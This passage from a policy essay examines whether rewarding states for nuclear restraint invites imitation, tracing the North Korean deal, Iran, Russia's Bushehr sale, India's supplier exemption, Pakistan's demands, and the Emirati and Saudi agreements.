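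The other alternative was to wait without a deal. Gilinsky, a critic of the agreement, estimated that the small reactor could make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and that the two larger ones would add ten and more than forty. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the deal, said North Korea could have produced enough plutonium for "hundreds and hundreds" of weapons over five or ten years. Those figures assume that North Korea would have finished the reactors and run them well, which is doubtful. But even a tenth of the capacity Gilinsky estimated would have yielded about five bombs a year.

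Waiting would also have let other states see a treaty member turn away inspectors and go on building. The Los Angeles Times mentioned the risk that a collapsing North Korea might sell bombs or nuclear fuel to countries in the Middle East, and Gilinsky reported American fears that a nuclear North Korea would push Japan toward nuclear weapons of its own. The critics tended to compare the deal with an outcome in which nobody set a bad example, but that outcome was not available in 1994.

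Weeks wrote five years later that critics had yet to propose a policy that would achieve the same results at a similar cost. Gilinsky nearly conceded this, writing that there was probably no peaceful way to stop the plutonium program without some reward for breaking the treaty, but objected to using reactors as the reward. The American negotiators would also have preferred to supply conventional power stations, which would have taken perhaps a third of the time to build, but North Korea insisted on nuclear ones.

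Some supporters expected the deal to set a good example. Berry (1995), in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, argued that if the United States could solve a case as hard as North Korea, it could solve most others. This was optimistic, since other governments might want the bomb for different reasons, and the deal eventually collapsed. A better reason to doubt that the payment encouraged imitation is that the United States gave way when refusing might have led to war on the Korean peninsula. Under the reputation models, other states can infer little from such a concession about how the United States would treat a state that could threaten it less.

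### North Korea's further demands

North Korea itself learned that threats could win concessions. Gilinsky compared the deal to paying a blackmailer for a photograph without getting the negative. North Korea did repeatedly threaten to restart its plants, over late oil, slow construction and the choice of South Korean reactors. In 2001 it asked for compensation for electricity lost to the construction delays.

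In 1998 American intelligence agencies reported that about 15,000 workers were digging an underground site in a mountain at Kumchang-ri, near North Korea's main nuclear center, and concluded that it would house a reactor or a reprocessing plant. North Korea said the site was civilian and refused access. In January 1999 it asked for a million tons of grain in exchange for a single visit, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In March North Korea agreed to several visits. In return, the United States promised food donations through the UN World Food Program, food programs of its own, and steps toward better relations. In May the inspectors found an unfinished site, which Weeks described as a huge empty tunnel, with no reactor or reprocessing plant. A second visit a year later found nothing new.

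Nobody outside North Korea knows whether it dug the tunnel to sell a look inside. American officials continued to suspect that it was meant for some other nuclear use. North Korea could get food for access even to an innocent tunnel, because the United States could not risk guessing wrong. A third state that took this as proof that feigned interest is rewarded would probably be disappointed if it tried the same thing. The tunnel was alarming mainly because it was close to a real plutonium plant, in a country that had already hidden nuclear waste from inspectors.

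In talks with the United States in the late 1990s, North Korea also asked for cash in return for ending its missile exports, and the United States refused. The export business was already established, so the demand doesn't show that the 1994 deal led North Korea to start it. At most, it shows that North Korea had come to expect payment for stopping things.

All of this evidence is about North Korea, the state that was paid, so finding out whether other states learned from the payment to make such demands requires looking at Iran.

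### Iran, the expected imitator

In July 1993, more than a year before the October 1994 agreement, the United States and North Korea issued a joint statement in which Washington said it was prepared to support supplying light-water reactors as part of a settlement. From then on, any government could see that such a deal was possible, so any effect on other states could have begun then.

Iran's nuclear program was already well under way. *An Assessment of Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Gerardi and Aharinejad, 1995) describes its known sites. A research reactor supplied by the United States had been running in Tehran since 1967. A German company began building two power reactors at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf, in the 1970s, but construction stopped with the 1979 revolution. Iran resumed work in 1984, during its war with Iraq, and Iraqi aircraft later bombed the site. In March 1990 Iran signed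 an outline agreement with the Soviet Union to complete the plant. In February 1993, five months before the joint statement, it agreed to buy two more reactors from China.

Evidence of an Iranian weapons effort also goes back to the 1980s. *The Russian-Iranian Reactor Deal* (Albright, 1995) quotes Warren Christopher, then US secretary of state, as saying that Iran had had an organized effort to acquire nuclear weapons since the mid-1980s. *Iran's Nuclear Menace* (Timmerman, April 1995) dates Iran's purchase of Chinese uranium enrichment equipment to July 1987. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in an interview that Iran was at war when the work began and wanted the capability in case its enemy turned to nuclear weapons (*Former Iranian President Admits to Country's Pursuit of Nuclear Weapons*, The Algemeiner, 2015).

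Both sources call for some caution, because an Iranian opposition group translated the interview and the US government was trying to stop sales to Iran when Christopher spoke. In an earlier interview with PBS (2012), Rafsanjani denied any military purpose, but his account supports the same dates, with slow work during the war and faster work between 1989 and 1997. Whatever its purpose, the program began long before anyone offered North Korea a reactor, so Iran, the example the critics chose, cannot be a case of new entry.

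The payment could still have sped up a program that already existed. In January 1995, less than three months after the Korean deal, Iran and Russia signed a contract to finish one of the Bushehr reactors. An accompanying protocol also provided for talks on a centrifuge plant, which would have allowed Iran to enrich uranium. Despite the suspicious timing, the plan to finish Bushehr predated the Korean deal, and Russian specialists had begun studying the site in April 1994. The protocol was also secret, which suggests that Iran wanted the centrifuge plant for its own sake, since a government hoping to be paid to give up such a plant would eventually have to tell the payer about it. The secrecy isn't conclusive, because North Korea had also hidden its plutonium work before bargaining over it.

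Iran's spending supports the same conclusion. Iran agreed to pay about $800 million for a reactor of the same general type that North Korea was to receive on terms so easy that Gilinsky called it a gift. In an interview in the Roanoke Times article *Iran's Oil Casts Doubt on Promise* (1995), Iran's nuclear chief, Reza Amrollahi, said the country had already put $6 billion into the project and wanted to finish it. He also denied that Iran wanted weapons. His denial is weak evidence, since North Korea had issued similar ones, but North Korea backed its bargaining by refusing inspections and giving formal notice that it would leave the treaty, and Iran did neither at the time.

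The best evidence for feigned interest is a single sentence in Timmerman's article. It says that Iran had apparently hoped to win the trade and aid offered to North Korea by hinting to Russia that it might leave the treaty if the United States kept opposing the Bushehr sale. If true, this would be close to what the critics predicted, that a third state would copy North Korea's threat to get the same reward. Timmerman, a strong critic of the Korean deal, gave no source. The trade journal Nucleonics Week had reported in September 1994 that Iran might leave the treaty over Western trade barriers, which is a simpler explanation for such a threat. Iran stayed in the treaty, and in 1995 Russia helped persuade it not to obstruct the treaty's extension.

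If Iran had sought a deal like North Korea's, it would probably have failed. On April 30, 1995, six months after promising North Korea reactors, Clinton announced a trade embargo on Iran, citing its nuclear program and its support for terrorism. Weeks thought that Iran would have to escalate considerably, perhaps by threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, before Washington would even consider rewards. Weeks also judged it politically impossible to pay both countries at once, because the Clinton administration was already fighting attempts in Congress to cut off money for the Korean project. The first payment used up political support that a second would have needed, whereas critics usually worry that one payment makes the next more likely.

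Iran did make a matching demand, but much later and in a different form. Mandala Projects, a 1997 case study, says that Iran cited the Korean reactors as evidence of an American double standard. Iran was complaining that it had been prevented from buying a reactor, not asking for a free one. A clearer example is a speech by Ali Larijani, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, in MEMRI's *Iranian Nuclear Chief Ali Larijani* (2005). Larijani said that two years of pressure had driven North Korea out of the treaty, after which the West had accepted its uranium enrichment. "So accept ours now," he told Western governments, adding that Iran might leave the treaty too if they used aggressive language.

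Larijani's speech is good evidence that Iranian officials watched North Korea and used its treatment in their own bargaining. It is weaker evidence about payment, because Larijani asked for permission to enrich and said that Iran wanted nothing else. The lesson he drew was about the failure of pressure, not the 1994 reactors. He also got the facts wrong, since the agreement North Korea reached that month called on it to give up its nuclear program. A government can evidently demand equal treatment with another state by citing terms that state never received.

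Larijani and Bolton both argued that a state could win concessions by holding out, and Larijani did so more than a year before Bolton's warning. Iran eventually got sanctions relief in the 2015 nuclear agreement. But by then it had a large enrichment program to bargain with, and it would have had that leverage whatever the United States had given North Korea.

The Iranian case is enough to refute the claim that any payment will lead watching states to start programs. It can't show how often payments do so, and it is a poor test of whether they do, because Iran already had a program. A fairer test would follow many countries that had no program in 1993 and count how many later started one. Outsiders also lack the internal Iranian records that would show whether ministers discussed the Korean reactors when they negotiated with Russia.

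### Russia and the Bushehr sale

Russia's use of the Korean deal is much easier to document. In February 1995, as Washington pressed Moscow to cancel the Bushehr contract, Russian Foreign Ministry spokesman Mikhail Demurin noted that the reactor was the same type the Clinton administration had approved for North Korea (Los Angeles Times, *Moscow to Press On With Reactor Sales to Iran*, 1995). Foreign Minister Andrei Kozyrev made the same comparison in April (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Report Casts New Doubt on Russia-Iran Deal*, 1995). Four years later, Weeks found that Russian officials were still regularly making it.

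Russia cited the Korean deal as a precedent for its own sale to Iran. The comparison was awkward for Washington because the International Atomic Energy Agency considered Iran a member in good standing, while North Korea was violating its inspection agreement. Albright answered that the two sales would have opposite effects, a sound distinction but one that takes longer to explain than Russia's argument. North Korea had agreed to trade a more dangerous program for a less dangerous one, whereas Iran had little to trade and would gain expertise and a cover for secret purchases.

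It is much less clear that the precedent caused the sale, because Russia had the client, the plan and a financial motive before it could cite the Korean deal. The Soviet Union had agreed in outline to finish Bushehr in 1990, and International Information Programs, a US government information service, dates a nuclear cooperation agreement between Russia and Iran to 1992. Russia also badly needed the money, and its atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said he saw no reason to give up the contracts, particularly since Iran was paying in convertible currency. His ministry had received $215 million in American aid for dismantling nuclear weapons, but American trade restrictions had cost it $450 million in possible uranium sales.

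The United States suggested that Russia might have a share in the reactor project in North Korea, then valued at about $4.5 billion, if it gave up the sale to Iran. The offer would have rewarded Russia's restraint with work on a project that was itself a reward for North Korea's. Russia kept the Iranian contract, although it had yielded to similar pressure in 1993, when it abandoned a $350 million sale of rocket engines to India after Washington threatened to cancel joint space projects. There is no sign that Russia made the Iranian deal in order to be paid to cancel it.

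The Korean precedent may have affected which parts of the Iranian deal survived. At a summit in May 1995, President Yeltsin agreed to drop the centrifuge plant but kept the reactor. The Korean example supported that division, since the United States was providing light-water reactors to a country that had to give up reprocessing and had separately promised not to enrich. Weeks recommended the Korean deal as a model for persuading Iran to renounce both reprocessing and enrichment. But other suppliers already refused to sell enrichment plants to countries they distrusted, so Yeltsin might well have made the same choice without the Korean deal.

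Russia also did not depend on the North Korean example for its argument. The Moscow Times' *Iran Asks Russia for More Nuclear Reactors* reported that in 1998, when Mikhailov's successor, Yevgeny Adamov, defended an expanded Russian role at Bushehr, he accused the West of hypocrisy for tolerating nuclear assistance to Israel and Pakistan, neither of which had been paid for nuclear restraint.

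## India: the civil nuclear deal and the demands that followed

India won access to nuclear trade on much easier terms than North Korea, which had to freeze its plutonium program to get its reactors. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would resume the civil nuclear trade it had cut off after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. India did not have to give up its nuclear weapons. A week later, Pakistan said it would seek a similar arrangement.

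### What India received and what it gave

India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water, both meant for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries responded in 1975 by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as Hibbs (2024) explains in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* The group, which now has 48 member governments, sets rules for nuclear exports by consensus. In 1992 the members agreed to make no significant new nuclear exports to any country outside the five recognized nuclear powers unless it opened all its nuclear activities to inspection, according to the group's own history, circulated by the International Atomic Energy Agency as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). India could not do that without exposing its weapons program. It also could not join the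 Non-Proliferation Treaty as a nuclear power, because the treaty recognizes only countries that had tested a device before 1967. In 1998 India and Pakistan each carried out several nuclear tests and declared themselves nuclear-armed.

Under the 2005 deal, the United States promised India reactors and fuel and said it would encourage its allies to supply them too. The two governments then needed three years to get the deal through Congress, conclude a 123 agreement and win an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. Asking for the exemption was awkward because the United States had pushed for the 1992 rule. Saira Bano recounts in *The Road to a US-Pakistan Nuclear Deal Begins in Islamabad*, published in The Diplomat, that American diplomats changed the draft three times to meet the concerns of countries such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. They eventually warned the holdouts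 that blocking the exemption would affect their relations with Washington. The group agreed in September 2008.

According to *India NSG Exemption* (2008), a summary of the decision, suppliers may sell India nuclear equipment and fuel for civil sites under international inspection. In return, India agreed to separate its civil and military facilities, accept inspections of the civil ones, sign an Additional Protocol, withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from other countries, and tighten its export controls. It also promised to continue the halt in nuclear testing it had declared after 1998.

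Most of this was restraint India already practiced. It had stopped testing seven years earlier and was proud of never having passed on its nuclear technology. The separation of civilian and military sites also left much on the military side. Naeem Salik, a retired Pakistani brigadier, counted eight power reactors outside inspection, along with India's breeder reactors, which can make plutonium for weapons. Salik added in *'Done Deal' Dangerous Precedent* (2008) that India produced only about 300 tons of uranium a year, too little for both its power stations and its weapons. Once it could import fuel for the power stations, it could use its own uranium for bombs.

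The deal set no limit on India's arsenal, which has grown since. Estimates in 2015 put it at 90 to 110 warheads. By early 2026 India had about 190, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Beijing Bulletin's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan*.

India has been slow to benefit from the deal. It signed cooperation agreements with at least ten supplier states and can buy uranium abroad. But Hibbs found in late 2024 that none of the 12 power plants India had planned with American and French companies had materialized. Officials in the supplier countries mainly blamed India's law on who pays for a nuclear accident. India repealed that law only in December 2025, as India Gazette's *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support* notes.

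### Whether India is a fair test

India's terms should have tempted imitators more than North Korea's did, because India kept what it had built. In the earlier example, a program costs a government $4 billion, is worth $3.5 billion to its own defense, and could be sold for $5 billion. The government needed a better than one in three chance of payment to justify building, because it had to give up the program to collect. If it could collect the $5 billion and keep the program, any chance above one in ten would be enough.

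The delay, however, makes India's example less attractive to follow. India waited 34 years between its first test and the end of the American ban. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $5 billion that arrives after 34 years is worth only about $950 million at the start, so the same government would need a slightly better than even chance of payment. It would also be shut out of most nuclear trade for those decades. A government that considered India's whole history, and not just the final deal, would be unlikely to see it as a quick way to make money.

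The deal also may not have been much of a payment for restraint. Verdier had placed India among the states that would demand too much in return for disarming, and in 2005 the United States obtained the much smaller concessions of inspections at some sites and a promise to go on behaving as before. The case is therefore a poor test of whether paying some states to stop leads others to start. It is more useful for testing matching demands and supplier precedent, because the United States had made an exception to a written rule that also shut out Pakistan and Israel, and both could see exactly what India had been given and they had not.

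### The "unique case" defense

Critics thought the exception would be hard to contain. Some members of Congress worried in 2005 that it would undercut U.S. efforts against the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programs. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2016), opponents within the Nuclear Suppliers Group argued that exempting India would betray the Non-Proliferation Treaty for strategic reasons that had little to do with nonproliferation. On Pakistan, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Double Standards & Pakistan's Quest for Nuclear Power* (2010) describes critics' warning that the deal would make it harder to refuse other countries the same treatment.

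American officials answered that India was a special case. In July 2005 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Nicholas Burns, a senior State Department official, had indicated that Pakistan would not get a similar deal just because India had one. Burns said the United States would have "individual relationships" with the two countries in civil nuclear matters, and praised India's record of not sharing its technology. Other officials pointed to A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The position had hardened by October 2008, when Richard Boucher, another State Department official, told reporters that the deal was "unique to India, not a model for anything else," according to Dawn.

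The reputation models give this defense some support, since a state can learn little from a concession made to a clearly different state. But it matters which differences the government making the concession stresses. Another government could acquire a clean export record or claim to have one. If that had been the real reason for the deal, any nuclear-armed state outside the treaty could have hoped to earn the same reward by good conduct.

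The main reason for the deal was China. Robert Blackwill, Bush's ambassador to India, wrote that without China as a factor "the Bush administration would not have negotiated the civil nuclear agreement". The administration saw a strong, democratic India as a counterweight to Chinese power. Commercial interests also helped. France, Russia, Britain, Germany and Italy had wanted to sell to India since the 1990s, when the Clinton administration rejected the idea, and Salik put the value of the Indian market at about $100 billion. Another state could not gain the same appeal by starting a nuclear program, because it would still lack India's billion people and long border with China. To the extent that the deal was made for reasons other than nonproliferation, it was harder to defend as policy but gave imitators less hope of a similar offer.

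The administration also gave up some of its freedom to repeat the offer. According to Bano, the conditions Congress attached included a pledge not to extend the deal to Pakistan or Israel. Any further exemption would also need the consent of every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and several members had agreed to India's exemption only under pressure.

### Ten years of Pakistani requests

On July 25, 2005, days after India's deal, a Pakistani foreign ministry spokesman told reporters in Islamabad that Pakistan would seek a similar arrangement. Mohan (2015), in *What a U.S.-Pakistan Nuclear Deal Could Mean for India*, remarks that Pakistan opposed India's deal while demanding one for itself. This was an unusually clear matching demand, because Pakistan named India's deal as the standard for its own. Pakistan did not need a new program to make the demand, since it had tested nuclear weapons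 in 1998.

Pakistan asked again in March 2006. Bush, standing beside General Pervez Musharraf in Islamabad, replied that "Pakistan and India are different countries with different needs and different histories", according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In 2008, when Pakistan was still pressing its demand, India's foreign minister said that India would not object to such a deal, but the United States still objected.

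The American tone softened under President Obama. In February 2010 Pakistan's ambassador in Washington said that talks on nuclear cooperation were under way and that Pakistan wanted an agreement like India's. The next month its foreign minister, army chief and intelligence chief came to Washington with nuclear cooperation on the agenda. Anne Patterson, the American ambassador in Islamabad, said the two governments were "beginning to have a discussion" about nuclear power. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation took this as a sign that the critics' fears were coming true. But it also quoted Daniel Markey, of the Council on Foreign Relations, who saw "zero chance" that Congress or the suppliers would approve a deal like India's.

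The softer tone probably owed more to Afghanistan than to the Indian precedent. The United States was fighting a war there and needed Pakistan's help, which gave Pakistani officials leverage they had lacked in 2005. India's deal gave them a model for their request but did not make the Americans any more able to grant it. When Pakistan repeated the request in June 2015, it got another noncommittal answer, as Bano reported in The Diplomat's *Pakistan*.

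### The terms on offer in 2015

Toby Dalton and Michael Krepon, two American nuclear analysts, proposed a different route for Pakistan that year. Dalton and Krepon (2015), in *A Normal Nuclear Pakistan*, argued that Pakistan could not follow India's path, because it was an ally of China and could pay for reactors only with cheap Chinese credit. They thought India's terms had already weakened the rules and that giving Pakistan the same ones would weaken them further. Instead, they suggested that Pakistan earn acceptance as a normal nuclear state by taking five steps:

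- give up its doctrine of "full spectrum" deterrence, which called for weapons against targets near and far, in favor of deterring major war
- keep its forces at lower readiness and limit short-range nuclear weapons
- stop blocking talks on a treaty to end production of bomb material, and reduce or halt its own production
- separate its civil and military nuclear sites
- sign the treaty banning nuclear tests without waiting for India

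India had taken only one of these steps, the separation of sites. It had not signed the test ban, and it went on making bomb material. Dalton and Krepon were in effect setting stricter terms for the second claimant, which is a sensible way to discourage a third. Those terms also made the proposal unattractive to Pakistan, whose case rested largely on equal treatment.

In October 2015 American newspapers reported that the Obama administration was exploring a similar bargain with Pakistan. If Pakistan limited its weapons to what it needed against India, the United States might support an eventual exemption for it in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The New York Times reported that officials feared Pakistan was about to deploy small battlefield weapons, which would be hard to keep secure. Both governments denied that they were in formal negotiations.

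If the reports were right, this episode comes closer to the critics' worry than anything else in the Indian case, because Pakistan had developed an alarming new weapon and the United States had begun to consider rewarding it for stopping. But Pakistan showed no interest in such a deal. Its foreign ministry said on October 19 that no deal was under discussion, and Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif said that the nuclear program could not be compromised. A government that had built battlefield weapons as bargaining chips would at least have asked what it could get for them. Pakistan had built them to stop an Indian invasion, and it wanted the terms India had received because they didn't limit weapons. Public refusals can be a bargaining tactic, but Pakistan's arsenal kept growing afterward and no deal followed.

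Even India's terms might not have satisfied everyone in Islamabad. Munir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador to the United Nations, wrote in 2014 that most Pakistanis did not think a "normal" status would make them safer, particularly if India did not also have to stop making bomb material. He preferred membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and pointed out that Pakistan already had a willing supplier in China.

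### China's reactors and Israel's request

Frustrated by the American refusals, Pakistan agreed to buy two power reactors from China. Under the 1992 rule, China should not have sold them, because Pakistan did not open all its nuclear activities to inspection. Pakistan thus got the reactors it had demanded, without any new restraint, but not the exemption or the recognition that went with it.

China defended these sales by claiming that it had concluded all the supply agreements before 1992, so the rule did not apply. If that is true, the 2005 deal with India did not cause the sales, though analysts often describe them as a consequence of the Indian exemption. Many other suppliers suspected that the claim was a pretext, but even so, China did not cite India in making it. Russia, by contrast, had openly cited North Korea's reactors when it defended its sale to Iran.

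The other members' reactions are better evidence for supplier precedent. When the group criticized Russia in 2001 for selling fuel to an Indian power station, Yevgeny Adamov, the minister who had earlier defended the Bushehr sale, threatened to withdraw Russia from the group. After 2008 many members objected to China's sales, but the group did not condemn them, which Bano links to the exemption it had just granted India. This is plausible, since governments that had made an exception for India were badly placed to enforce the rule against China. But Adamov's threat also shows that large exporters were ignoring the rule years before the United States asked for an exception. Without the exemption, China might well have made the sales anyway and faced a little more criticism.

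Israel, the third nuclear-armed state that never signed the treaty, reportedly asked the suppliers for a similar exemption. This too was a matching demand, since Israel had its weapons long before 2005 and started nothing new to make the request. The suppliers did not grant it. The usual reasons for refusing Pakistan did not apply to Israel, a close American partner with no equivalent of the Khan network. But Israel lacked India's value as a counterweight to China and a market large enough to interest French and Russian reactor builders.

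### Pakistan's faster production

Pakistan also sped up its production of bomb material after the deal. Dalton and Krepon estimated in 2015 that it could make perhaps 20 warheads a year, while India seemed to be making about five. Pakistan's program dated from the early 1970s, so this was not a case of a new state starting to build. Pakistan was not hoping for payment, either. Its officials feared the effect Salik had described, that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for weapons.

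The harm came from what the United States gave India, and Pakistan would have had as much cause to worry if India had received the fuel for some other reason. A state offering a reward could avoid this harm by choosing a different one, such as money for solar power, or by insisting on a cap on weapons. India's arsenal has since grown by roughly eight warheads a year, faster than the 2015 estimate, which is consistent with Pakistan's fear. But the Stockholm institute also finds that India is increasingly developing missiles that can reach targets throughout China, and India would need more warheads for that purpose in any case.

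It is hard to say how much of Pakistan's acceleration the deal explains. Dalton and Krepon date the buildup from 1998, seven years before Bush and Singh met. In 2004 the Indian army adopted a plan for rapid, limited attacks on Pakistan, and Pakistani planners cited it when they developed battlefield nuclear weapons. Pakistan would probably have wanted more plutonium even without the deal.

### States without weapons

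The deal mostly gave India an exemption to buy reactors and fuel. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons and accept full inspections can already buy these without one. To get India's deal, such a country would have to leave the treaty, lose its suppliers, build a bomb under threat of sanctions or attack, and then persuade 48 governments to let it buy what it could have bought at the start. It is therefore very unlikely that a country would start a weapons program to get the same reward.

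Pakistan and Israel, the states that asked for the same terms as India, already had nuclear weapons. The North Korean and Iranian programs that worried Congress in 2005 began before the deal, so they were not new entrants either. The deal's influence on other unarmed states cannot be ruled out, because few governments have opened their records of nuclear decisions made since then.

A subtler lesson is that the United States may eventually forgive a friend that builds the bomb. This would lower the expected punishment for building rather than offer a reward for stopping, and it would matter most to governments that wanted weapons for their own defense. India's weapons may have helped its case. Hibbs suggests that Republican leaders in Washington began to take India seriously because of its 1998 tests, and Salik accused Ashley Tellis, an American analyst who helped design the deal, of welcoming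 a larger Indian arsenal as a check on China. The countries with most reason to notice would be American partners that also fear China, such as Japan and South Korea. But these are treaty members with large civil nuclear industries that depend on foreign trade, and building weapons would immediately cut them off from the nuclear trade that India waited 34 years to regain.

### The queue for membership

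The dispute over equal treatment has since moved to membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Membership would add little to India's trade, because the exemption already lets it buy what it needs. But it would give India a say in the rules and support its claim to equal standing with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, according to another paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2016).

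India and Pakistan both applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. According to participants Hibbs cites, China encouraged Pakistan to apply alongside India and made clear that it would not accept India unless Pakistan had a path to membership too. India wanted the group to judge it on its own merits, while Pakistan and China wanted the same criteria for every applicant outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *No decision on India's NSG membership* (World Nuclear News, 2016) reports that members meeting in Seoul that June made no decision but agreed to keep talking. Rafael Grossi, who led the group's search for a compromise at the time, later recalled that "we got very close", according to Firstpost's *IAEA chief lauds India's cancer care, wants country in NSG*.

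Neither country has joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which still had 48 members in May 2026, according to the group's own presentation that month. In July 2025 the Indian government told parliament that its application remained under consideration and that it had no plan to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty to gain entry. It understood that no member openly opposed the application but that some had raised procedural objections, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (2025). India was still gathering support in June 2026, when Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to its bid, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*.

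Pakistan's matching demand has not won it an exemption, but with China's backing it has helped to keep India from a further reward, an effect that critics of the deal did not dwell on. The consensus rule makes membership matter more to both countries, because whichever joined first could veto the other. Pakistan has kept up the complaint it first made in 2005. In October 2026 it warned that discriminatory nuclear exemptions were undermining nonproliferation in South Asia, Sputnik Arabic (2026) reported. Days later a Pakistani diplomat asked the UN General Assembly for equal access to peaceful nuclear technology, according to Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan stresses equitable access to nuclear technology* (2026).

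## The Gulf and South Korea: when one state's terms reopen another's

The United States broke no promise when it refused Pakistan the terms it had given India. The United Arab Emirates is in a stronger position because, when it gave up enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, it obtained a written assurance that its terms would be at least as good as those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that may eventually allow enrichment there.

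### The Emirati clause

The Emirates had no enrichment plant to trade away in 2009. A year earlier it had announced a policy of buying reactor fuel abroad instead of making it, and Article 7 of the agreement turned that policy into a legal obligation. The Emirates also had to bring into force an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers, before American exports could begin. In return it gained access to American reactors and technology for 30 years, and the United States agreed to help keep it supplied with fuel. The bargain fits Volpe's advice to reward states before they have anything to dismantle.

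President Obama's letter to Congress, printed with the agreement's text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), describes the assurance that Emirati terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the region in a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement. The negotiators modeled this on a 1981 agreement with Egypt.

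The clause turns a demand for matching terms into a contractual right. Pakistan had to argue that its case resembled India's, and American officials could answer that India was unique. The Emirates only has to show that a neighbor has better terms, without starting a program, hinting at one or explaining why it deserves equal treatment.

Still, the clause gives the Emirates a strong claim in a negotiation, but not permission to build a centrifuge plant. Under Article 14 either government can ask for a review at any time, but both must agree to any change in the terms. If the Emirates began to enrich without that agreement, the United States could stop all cooperation, demand the return of what it had supplied, and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Even then, the ban on enrichment would continue for as long as usable American-supplied material or equipment remained in the country.

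A government that signs first risks seeing its neighbors hold out for more. An equal-terms clause removes much of that risk, but it also makes every later concession more expensive for the payer. In the simplified version of Verdier's model, a payer restrained nine of ten states by offering the first three a common treaty and making separate deals with the next six. Each state's restraint was worth 12, and each negotiation cost 2.5. If every state that has already signed holds an equal-terms clause, the deal with the fourth state costs 9.5, made up of 4 for the state itself, 2.5 for the negotiation and an extra 1 for each of the first three. The fifth costs 11.5. The sixth would cost 13.5, more than its restraint is worth, so the payer stops at five states instead of nine.

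In this example the clause protects the early signers but leaves four more states unrestrained. It might also make a payer less willing to be generous, since a concession to one state becomes a concession to several. It did not stop the United States from signing the Saudi agreement.

### How standard the gold standard was

Obama hoped other countries in the region would follow the Emirati model, and at first this looked possible. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, reported in 2009 that Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had each agreed the year before, in preliminary arrangements with Washington, not to pursue sensitive nuclear technologies. But few governments made the promise binding. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 US nuclear cooperation agreements in place. Only two, with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet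 the gold standard.

The reward for meeting this standard was small, because most partners got access to American nuclear technology without giving up enrichment. Japan even has advance American consent to reprocess spent fuel from its power stations. The Emirates' additional gain was largely prestige. More than 15 years after the signing, the UAE Embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* page still described the agreement as the "Gold Standard". Such a small reward was unlikely to tempt any state to start a program or pretend to, and equally unlikely to persuade many to accept the same restraint.

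The count of 26 also helps show how unusual the Saudi terms are. Supporters of the Saudi agreement use it to argue that the gold standard is the wrong standard of comparison, and Menton thinks they have a point about renouncing enrichment. The terms on inspections are more unusual. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, suggested that only two American partners had accepted the Additional Protocol, but Menton points out that only two have not, Argentina and Brazil, which have their own regional inspection system. The United States has also never supplied enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the Saudi deal. Saudi Arabia's exemption from the wider inspections and the possibility that it will receive an American enrichment plant are therefore much greater departures from past practice than its refusal to renounce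 enrichment.

### A decade of Saudi refusals

The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated for more than ten years, but the talks repeatedly stalled because Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment and reprocessing or accept the Additional Protocol. Its national plan, approved in 2017, called for two large power reactors and studies of fuel production. In 2023 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the kingdom intended to develop the whole fuel cycle, from processing uranium ore to exporting reactor fuel. The economic case for this was weak. Saudi Arabia had no power reactors, and a 2022 survey by two international agencies had found that mining its known uranium ore would be "severely uneconomic".

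In March 2018 Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that the kingdom did not want a bomb, but that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible." In June the foreign minister repeated the warning, and in 2022 a later foreign minister said that if Iran got a working weapon, "all bets are off."

Members of both American parties wanted strict terms. Marco Rubio, then a senator, wrote a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol. It did not pass. A law for fiscal year 2020 requires only that a president who drops the protocol requirement send Congress a report explaining why. The Trump administration, with Rubio as secretary of state, sent that report in November 2025, the same month the two governments declared their negotiations complete.

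### The agreement of July 2026

Wright and Prince Abdulaziz signed the agreement in July 2026, and Trump announced it on July 22. A two-year joint study of enrichment begins when the agreement takes effect. If both governments then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could host an enrichment plant using American technology. The first limit would be 5 percent uranium-235, enough for most power reactors. After a second study, the two governments could raise it to 20 percent. That is far more than the 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran, and reaching it takes most of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium, about 90 percent.

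The agreement does not oblige the United States to supply a plant. Press reports describe a possible "black box" arrangement, in which Americans would build and run the plant and keep Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The Wall Street Journal also reported that if the study came out against an American plant, Saudi Arabia could develop enrichment on its own or with another supplier after ten years. Two side letters that may cover these points remain secret.

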